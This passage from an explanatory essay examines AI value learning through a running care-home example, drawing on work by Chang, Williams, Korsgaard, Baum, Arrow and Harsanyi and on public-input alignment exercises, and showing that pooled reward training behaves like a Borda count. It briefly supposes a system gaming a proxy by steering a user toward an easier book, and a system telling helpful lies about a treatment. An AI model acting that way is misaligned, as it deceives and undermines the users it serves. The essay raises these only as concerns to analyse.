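| New job with every weekend at home | 9 | 5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |

The two weightings give different answers about the new job, even on slightly better terms, so the system would leave the choice to Ana. If she could spend every weekend at home, the job would come out ahead under both weightings. The idea is only a sketch, and somebody has to justify counting 40% as a reasonable weight but not 35%.

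*AI Agents and Hard Choices* also criticises Chang for handing choices back too readily. A self-driving car that gave every hard choice to its passenger would be dangerous, and someone who can't decide between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona can happily toss a coin. This criticism seems right, since Chang's own examples of hard choices include cereal or a doughnut, and an assistant that consulted Ana about every such choice would be exhausting.

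Her argument is much more convincing about jobs and marriages, where the choice affects what sort of person someone becomes. An assistant should leave these choices to Ana even if it could predict her answer. But it can still learn which options are on a par for her and what she has committed to.

### Things a person has to do herself

Suppose Ana stays and starts writing a history of her father's village. Her assistant could finish the book in an afternoon, probably in better prose, but then she wouldn't have written it herself.

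Bernard Williams used the term "ground projects" for the commitments that give a person's life meaning and give her a reason to go on living. He thought utilitarianism could not take such projects seriously, because it requires a person to abandon hers whenever doing so would produce more good overall. He objected that this cuts people off from their own actions by treating them as a channel for producing the most good.

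Christine Korsgaard arrives at a related view by asking what makes someone a single person. Ana has conflicting desires but only one body, so she has to decide which desire to act on, and in deciding she acts as one agent. She also has to act as one agent over time, because a career or a friendship takes years. Korsgaard concludes that a life is something a person leads, not just a series of experiences she has. So it matters to Korsgaard whether Ana changed herself or something else changed her, even if the result is the same.

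The argument against value learning needs only part of this:

1. Some of what Ana values consists in her doing something, such as writing the book, bringing up her children or apologising to her sister.
2. If a machine does it for her, she hasn't done it.
3. So a machine that delivered everything she valued would destroy some of it.

The philosopher John Tasioulas makes participation central to his humanistic ethics of AI for a similar reason. He thinks that taking part, alone and with others, is central to human well-being, and that procedures matter as well as outcomes.

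A defender of value learning can accept all this and include it in what the system learns. A system that evaluates whole histories, including how the book came to exist, can take into account whether Ana wrote it herself, and so leave the writing to her. It can still help as an editor would, by checking dates or commenting on a draft. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, consider machines that help people improve their moral reasoning, as judged by each person's own values.

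This is a good reply, because it shows that a machine can represent these goods even though it can't deliver them. But it's hard to know where help should stop. Ana would welcome a spelling checker and refuse a ghostwriter, but she may have no settled view about suggested outlines or rewritten paragraphs. A system that scores well whenever "Ana wrote it herself" is true might also take shortcuts, such as steering her towards a shorter and easier book.

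Some projects also depend on other people needing the result. People still enjoy their achievements in chess although computers play it better. But suppose Ana were a scientist looking for a treatment for her father's illness, and a machine could find one by Friday. She would lose her project, but she would not want the machine to wait for her, because it could respect her agency here only by leaving her father ill, which she would think monstrous.

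### Narrow and ambitious systems

Most of these difficulties matter little for an assistant that orders Ana's groceries. It needs only a rough description of her tastes, whether or not anything in her brain corresponds to that description, and it doesn't need to account for what she would have liked after a different childhood. A name and address are enough to identify her. The difficulties become serious for a system that is supposed to learn everything she cares about and apply it to situations nobody has lived through.

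Chang's argument is also mainly a problem for ambitious value learning, which would have to assign values now to lives that Ana has not yet committed to. A narrow tool faces this problem when someone uses it for a large decision. A career-ranking app, for example, could compare two careers without ranking them when reasonable weightings disagree.

The argument about a person's own agency also applies to narrow tools, because people already ask chatbots to write their essays, apologies and wedding speeches. A chatbot can handle such a request without a theory of the person's whole life by asking whether they want a finished speech or help writing their own.

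## Whose values count among many people

So far the assistant has worked for Ana alone. Suppose her father's care home installs one AI system for everybody. It plans the night shifts, assigns rooms and writes to families about how their relatives are doing. The residents, their families, the carers and the owner all want different things from it.

Many people would say that such a system should learn the values of everyone concerned, so that its programmers don't impose their own. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, replies that a society has no single set of values for a machine to discover. Designers first have to make three decisions:

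- **Standing:** whose values count?
- **Measurement:** how does the system find out what those values are?
- **Aggregation:** how does it combine them?

What a system does depends on whose values it learns and how it learns them. Baum's main example is a self-driving car, whose energy use per mile can vary by 13% depending on how its makers program it. A car that learns only from its passengers may drive fast, because the pollution mostly harms other people. But if the car asks a passenger who drives fast herself, she may say that cars should save energy. The car's speed therefore depends on whether it learns from her or from everyone, and on whether it watches her or asks her.

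Designers can't leave these decisions to the system, because it needs a starting answer before it can consult anybody. Baum compares this to how women first won the vote in the United States and elsewhere, through a vote among men. If the care home's system began by consulting only the families who pay the bills, those families would decide whether the carers got a say.

This weakens some reasons for consulting society more than others. Designers can't avoid ethical choices by deferring to the public, and if they hope a crowd will choose wisely, they need a standard of wisdom that doesn't come from the crowd. But people still have some claim to a say in what affects them. The owner of the home imposes less by asking 100 families than by asking none, even though the owner has to decide whom to ask.

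Consulting people also gives them a reason to interfere with the result. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers how someone could bias such a system by influencing any of the three decisions. They could even change the society it learns from, through fertility policy or, at worst, genocide.

### Whose judgements have shaped chatbots

For most chatbots, companies have counted the values of people they paid. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, whose training method ChatGPT inherited, reports that the company hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or South-East Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and selected the contractors partly for how closely their judgements matched the researchers' own.

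Later projects asked more people. The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, records 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. It links each person's ratings to their background and stated values, so researchers can check how the results depend on whom they ask. But Kirk and colleagues recruited participants online and worked mostly in English, which excludes much of the world. Companies also don't have to train their models on PRISM.

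In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Participants cast 38,252 votes on short statements and added 1,127 statements of their own. Anthropic's researchers merged similar statements, turned those with broad support into principles, and trained a model on them. About half of the ideas in these principles matched those in Anthropic's own constitution. The new model was about as capable as one trained on the company's version, and showed less bias on a test covering nine types of social stereotype. Anthropic kept its own constitution, but said in 2024 that it had added one principle from this research, on disability rights, for Claude 3.

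In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. One grant supported the moral graph interviews by Klingefjord and colleagues. In 2025, the company asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge chatbot answers and compared their judgements with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI reported that people mostly agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they disagreed.

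When Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own exercises, each company chose which results to adopt. A thousand people chosen to represent a country are better evidence of public opinion than 40 contractors, but consulting them doesn't give them power over the outcome. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, point out that the public could also have a say in whether to build a system at all, what data to collect, and what to train the system to do. At present, they write, a small number of people make many of these choices. They would involve everyone affected, if necessary through organisations that understand the technology. A deliberative council could decide how much weight each group gets, but somebody would still have to appoint it.

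### Those who give no feedback

These exercises collected ratings from adults, but about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Baum thinks leaving them out may do limited harm, because parents usually look after their children's interests. However, opinions differ by age. Young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, for example, so a system that learned only from adults would probably be less accepting.

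Nobody can survey people who don't exist yet, although they could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. If a system learns only from living people, its concern for future generations will depend on how much living people care about them, which is hard to measure. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that found people discount future gains and losses at rates from −6%, where the future matters more than the present, to infinity, where it doesn't matter at all. At 3% a year, a harm a century away counts for about a twentieth of the same harm today.

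Designers also have to decide whether to count what animals want. Robots already manage livestock on some farms. A robot that learned only from the farm's managers could treat the animals worse than farmhands do now, because some farmhands feel sympathy for them. A robot that also learned from the animals might find ways to treat them better, or might conclude that it should set them free. It could watch a cow or scan its brain, but the programmers would have to make sweeping assumptions to infer what the cow wants from this.

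The usual substitute is a proxy, someone who speaks for those who can't speak for themselves. Ana could do this for her father if he developed severe dementia. Different proxies can give different answers, as a farmer and an animal-rights campaigner would on a cow's behalf. Because animals and future people are so numerous, the choice of proxy could determine the overall result.

Some writers think that sufficiently advanced AI systems should also have standing. Baum describes a proposal by the legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard, whose criteria include self-consciousness and the ability to pursue a group's benefit. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks that people shouldn't build systems that would deserve standing. One difficulty is that a developer could copy an AI system a million times, and if each copy had a vote, they could outvote everybody else. Baum thinks it would arguably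 be unjust to exclude them for that reason alone, and compares this to apartheid, under which a white minority denied the vote to the black majority. Counting identical copies as a single voter might help at first, but copies that do different work could come to want different things.

### Two theorems about combining preferences

Suppose everyone agrees about who counts and what each of them wants. Combining their wishes can still go wrong. Imagine that three families are choosing visiting hours:

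| Family | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | Morning | Afternoon | Evening |
| Mrs Silva's | Afternoon | Evening | Morning |
| Mr Okafor's | Evening | Morning | Afternoon |

Two of the three families prefer morning to afternoon, two prefer afternoon to evening, and two prefer evening to morning. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each family's own preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

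The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule can't solve every problem of this kind. Suppose there are at least three options, and we want a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one group ranking without circles. Arrow's theorem is that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers *x* to *y*, the group ranks *x* above *y*.
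- **Independence:** how the group ranks *x* and *y* depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- **No dictator:** there is nobody whose preferences always decide the result.

Taking a majority vote on each pair of options meets these three conditions but can produce a circle. Other rules avoid circles by violating independence, so a losing option can change which of the others wins.

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. A rule could also consider how strongly people feel, and in 1955 John Harsanyi proved what such a rule must look like under certain assumptions. Each person's preferences among gambles must obey axioms like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and so must the group's. Whenever every individual is indifferent between two gambles, the group must be indifferent too. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social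 Choice Structure of Alignment*, use this theorem to justify judging an AI system by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

W(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The result is striking because Harsanyi didn't assume that we should add utilities up. But his theorem doesn't specify the weights, and anyone who sets them has to compare how much things matter to different people.

Harsanyi's assumption about the group's preferences is also open to dispute. Suppose giving the quiet room to Ana's father would be just as good as giving it to Mrs Silva. A weighted sum then scores tossing a coin for the room no higher than handing it to Mrs Silva. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives both people a chance. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that fair treatment is part of what each person gets, so their utilities should already include it.

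### How pooled comparisons count votes

Companies that train a reward model on many raters' comparisons are also combining preferences, though they usually describe this as estimating how good each answer is. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count. Under this voting rule, with three options, each voter gives 2 points to her first choice, 1 to her second and 0 to her last.

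Suppose the care home trains its letter-writing system on comparisons made by 100 families. After a bad night, the system can send a full account (A), a short, reassuring summary (B), or a wordier version of B (C).

| Letter | 60 families | 40 families | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full account | First | Last | 60 × 2 + 40 × 0 = 120 |
| B: short summary | Second | First | 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140 |
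| C: wordy summary | Last | Second | 60 × 0 + 40 × 1 = 40 |

A beats B by 60 votes to 40, and beats C by the same margin. But B wins the Borda count by 140 points to 120, because all 100 families prefer B to C.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, give a short proof that training does the same. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's average predicted rate of winning equals its actual rate. A higher score means a higher predicted rate, so the answer that wins more often on average must have the higher score. Here, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%. The best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. A model with these scores predicts that only 42% of families would choose A over B, when in fact 60% do. (The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for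 each answer, and the figures assume that families compare every pair equally often.)

The families may also feel more or less strongly about the letters. Suppose these are their utilities, on a scale that we can compare between families:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 60 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Each of the 40 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 840 | 640 | 320 |

Option A now has the greatest total utility and wins a majority against each rival, yet training still ranks B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this can happen even when, in every pair, most people choose the option with the higher average utility.

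But suppose the 60 families valued B at 9 instead of 4, and the other 40 valued A at 0 instead of 6. B would have the greater total, 940 to 600, but the rankings and every comparison would stay the same. This is why Siththaranjan and colleagues can also prove that no method will always recover average utility from such comparisons, however many it uses.

The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them, which could suit a letter that every family receives. Its critics say it rewards blandness. Either way, the care home ought to know that it is using a voting rule and have a reason for choosing this one.

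When an AI system is trained on feedback pooled from many people, a minority with a lot at stake can do badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from students, most of whom come from high-income families. The wealthier students prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most users a little reading, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

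Small technical choices can change the winner. Many developers first take a majority vote on each pair of answers, then train on the results. According to Halpern and colleagues, this amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins two of these contests, so it would come first. A would also win if the home left C out of the comparisons. Since C is a padded version of B, the result depends on how many versions of the same letter the system wrote.

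Families who understood the rule could exploit it. If 21 of the 60 who want a full account pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 119 and A would win with 120. Hired contractors may have little reason to do this, but participants in a public vote on a contested issue might have more.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that raters disagree or are applying different standards. They tested this on data in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. One version of the new model did so 32.1% of the time, but only 13.4% when it judged answers by the bottom of their range. Judging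 this way, it was 66.2% accurate about helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

That caution makes sense for harmful answers, but when people want different things, it would give a veto to whoever dislikes an answer most, which is a moral choice that needs a separate justification.

### Other ways to combine feedback

Developers can reduce the effect of near-duplicates such as C by giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, but they then have to define closeness. Halpern and colleagues also describe a less visible problem, which arises because real reward models calculate scores from features that many answers share instead of giving each answer its own score. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that such a model can rank an answer above one that every rater prefers. This can happen when training gets a few comparisons wrong in order to fit many others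 that depend on the same features. The Borda count would never produce such a ranking with a separate score for each answer.

Asking each rater for slightly more information could help a lot, at least in theory. If every rater compares only one pair, an even split could mean that nobody cares much or that two camps feel strongly. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to tell these cases apart.

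When the majority's preferences form a cycle, a system can choose at random. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that, on average, the random choice at least ties with any alternative in a majority comparison. For the visiting hours, it gives each time of day a probability of one third. For the letters, it always picks A, because A beats both rivals.

Halpern and colleagues report that maximal lotteries also protect total utility better in the worst case than the Borda count does. The potential loss is greatest when people choose very reliably, because a reliable rater picks A over B nearly every time whether she prefers it slightly or strongly. For such raters, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total to the total a rule delivers is at least about twice as high for the Borda count as for a maximal lottery. No rule that uses only one anonymous comparison from each rater can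 guarantee a much lower ratio than the lottery.

Choosing a person at random and letting her answer decide removes the incentive to lie. Her answer matters only if the system picks her, and then a lie would get her something she likes less. For the letters, this rule would choose A 60% of the time and B 40%. Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse this rule and also show how to maximise total utility while limiting how much any person or group can lose. Their proofs assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the same known features. A lottery may be acceptable for the style of a letter, but few families would accept one to decide who gets painkillers.

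### A model for each person

The care home could send the full account to the 60 families who want it and the short summary to the other 40, so that everyone gets their first choice. This is the advantage of Russell's proposal that machines learn a separate model of each person's preferences. In his reply to Gardels, he argues that a system maximising the sum of everyone's utilities would automatically respect their differences. If an action affected only people in China, or only Americans, the system would go by the preferences of the group affected.

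Ana's father and Mrs Silva can't both have the quiet room. The proposal's separate model for each person describes this conflict accurately but doesn't settle it. Russell accepts that such conflicts require trade-offs, whoever makes them.

Russell also says that one person's right to life should always override another's religious belief that he should be killed. Most people would agree, but Russell is relying on a moral limit that an unrestricted sum of utilities doesn't guarantee, since enough believers with strong enough preferences could outweigh one life. Even where people's wishes don't conflict, Halpern and colleagues mention the worry that a system tailored to each user will narrow what she reads and reinforce what she already thinks.

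### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many AI systems, each following norms that the people affected have agreed on for its role, instead of one powerful system that serves humanity's combined preferences. They also think that pooled ratings mix raters' judgments with their preferences. A rater may judge that a letter is honest and still prefer a comforting one, and a single score can't show which she meant.

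In the care home, this approach includes people whom the vote on letters left out. The letters are about the residents, who may not want their families to read about every bad night. Residents, families and carers might agree that a letter must report any fall, and that residents who can decide for themselves may keep the rest private. People who disagree about religion or politics can often agree on norms like these.

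Gabriel has a similar aim in his 2020 article, where he looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. He considers three sources: existing agreement on human rights, what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, and democratic procedures. He and Geoff Keeling argue in a 2025 paper that developers should be able to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects, and that principles from a fair process would let them do so.

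However, people may disagree. If families want cameras in the bedrooms and carers don't, somebody has to decide what happens in the meantime, and requiring everyone's consent favours whoever likes the present arrangement. We could instead ask what reasonable people would agree to, but then somebody has to decide who is reasonable. A resident with severe dementia can't take part under either approach, so his protection depends on who speaks for him.

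### A floor of objective standards

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object to negotiated norms because a fair procedure among people with harmful values may endorse those values. They propose a minimum standard that no preference can lower. An AI system should aim to be competent, meaning that it actually solves the user's problem, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond this minimum, people's values can decide tone, language, local customs and many trade-offs.

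Kazeev and Phan cite evidence that people say they value accuracy and honesty but reward answers that agree with them. People also hold systematic misconceptions, such as overestimating how many people live in extreme poverty, and a system that learned from their approval could repeat them. Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a limit rather than one goal among others, because a system that only pursued good outcomes would learn to tell helpful lies, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works to persuade a patient to keep taking it.

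If the care home adopted this floor, its system could not leave a fall out of the short summary to please families, even if all 100 preferred the letter that way. The floor would still allow either a full account or an honest summary.

Somebody also has to choose the floor and interpret it. We can check a statement against the facts, but we can't use facts to decide that lawfulness belongs on the list and compassion doesn't. Kazeev and Phan recognise that laws can be unjust or can require a company to withhold information. They also base how strictly they enforce honesty on what users will tolerate, so a system may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a testimonial. They defend the floor as what people want from AI when they reflect on it. That makes it less of an imposition, but it also appeals to idealised preferences, so someone still has to choose how people should reflect.

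### An impartial view from many standpoints

Another way to settle conflicts is to ask what someone with no stake in them would decide. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own class, race, talents or religion. People can't really forget who they are. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a language model could approach the same impartiality by drawing on many perspectives, since it has no class or childhood of its own and has learned from the arguments of rich and poor, conservatives and progressives. Neuman calls this a "view from everywhere" and presents it as a hypothesis to test.

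Neuman acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that some groups write far more of the training text than others, and companies then adjust the model using raters and policies of their own choosing. The model's apparent impartiality may just reflect the outlook of the people with the most influence over its training. A model may also have learned to sound balanced, so that it recommends compromise and obscures how deeply people disagree. The question of standing, or whose values count, therefore remains, because someone chooses which texts and raters the model learns from.

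Even an impartial judge would need a principle for weighing people's interests when they conflict. Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would choose whatever gives the highest average utility. Rawls thought that people who didn't know their place in society would protect basic liberties, and would allow inequalities only if these helped the worst-off. Suppose one way of running the home is worth 2 points to every resident, while another is worth 4 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Harsanyi's chooser would take the unequal arrangement, because it averages 2.5, but concern for the worst-off favours the equal one.

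### Whether human preferences deserve to be followed

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, doubt that a powerful AI system should follow human preferences at all. Some people are sadists, and humanity's moral record suggests that a system aligned with our preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They are less concerned about a personal assistant that significantly affects only its owner than about systems that could shape humanity's future.

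They consider what evolution implies about our values. Imagine learning that someone gave you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Your belief might still be true, but you would no longer have good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection has had a similar effect on our values:

1. Natural selection strongly influenced what we value.
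2. It favoured values that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.
3. Therefore, our values are unjustified.

If this argument applies to all our values, it leaves nothing to align a system with. Telling the system to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, would not help because, as Dale and Saad point out, the argument also undermines our judgement that the system should follow it. Critics reply that the argument proves too much, because it would also undermine many of our other beliefs. Dale and Saad agree that versions of the argument aimed at all values are probably the least plausible.

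The philosopher Sharon Street concludes instead that moral truths depend on our attitudes. Etiquette is like this, since nobody thinks our ancestors' history could have misled us about which table manners are really correct. Her view answers the argument from evolution, but people's attitudes differ, so designers would still have to decide whose count.

Narrower arguments from evolution are more useful. Philosophers have used them to challenge selfishness, the desire for retribution and the preference for our own species. If people favour humans over other animals mainly because evolution disposed them to, surveys of people are poor evidence of how much animals matter. But knowing that a belief has a suspect origin isn't enough to work out what to believe instead. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach, which would give several moral views influence over what a system does. This would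 avoid relying entirely on one set of doubtful values, although whoever decides how much influence each view gets has to use judgement that evolution also shaped.
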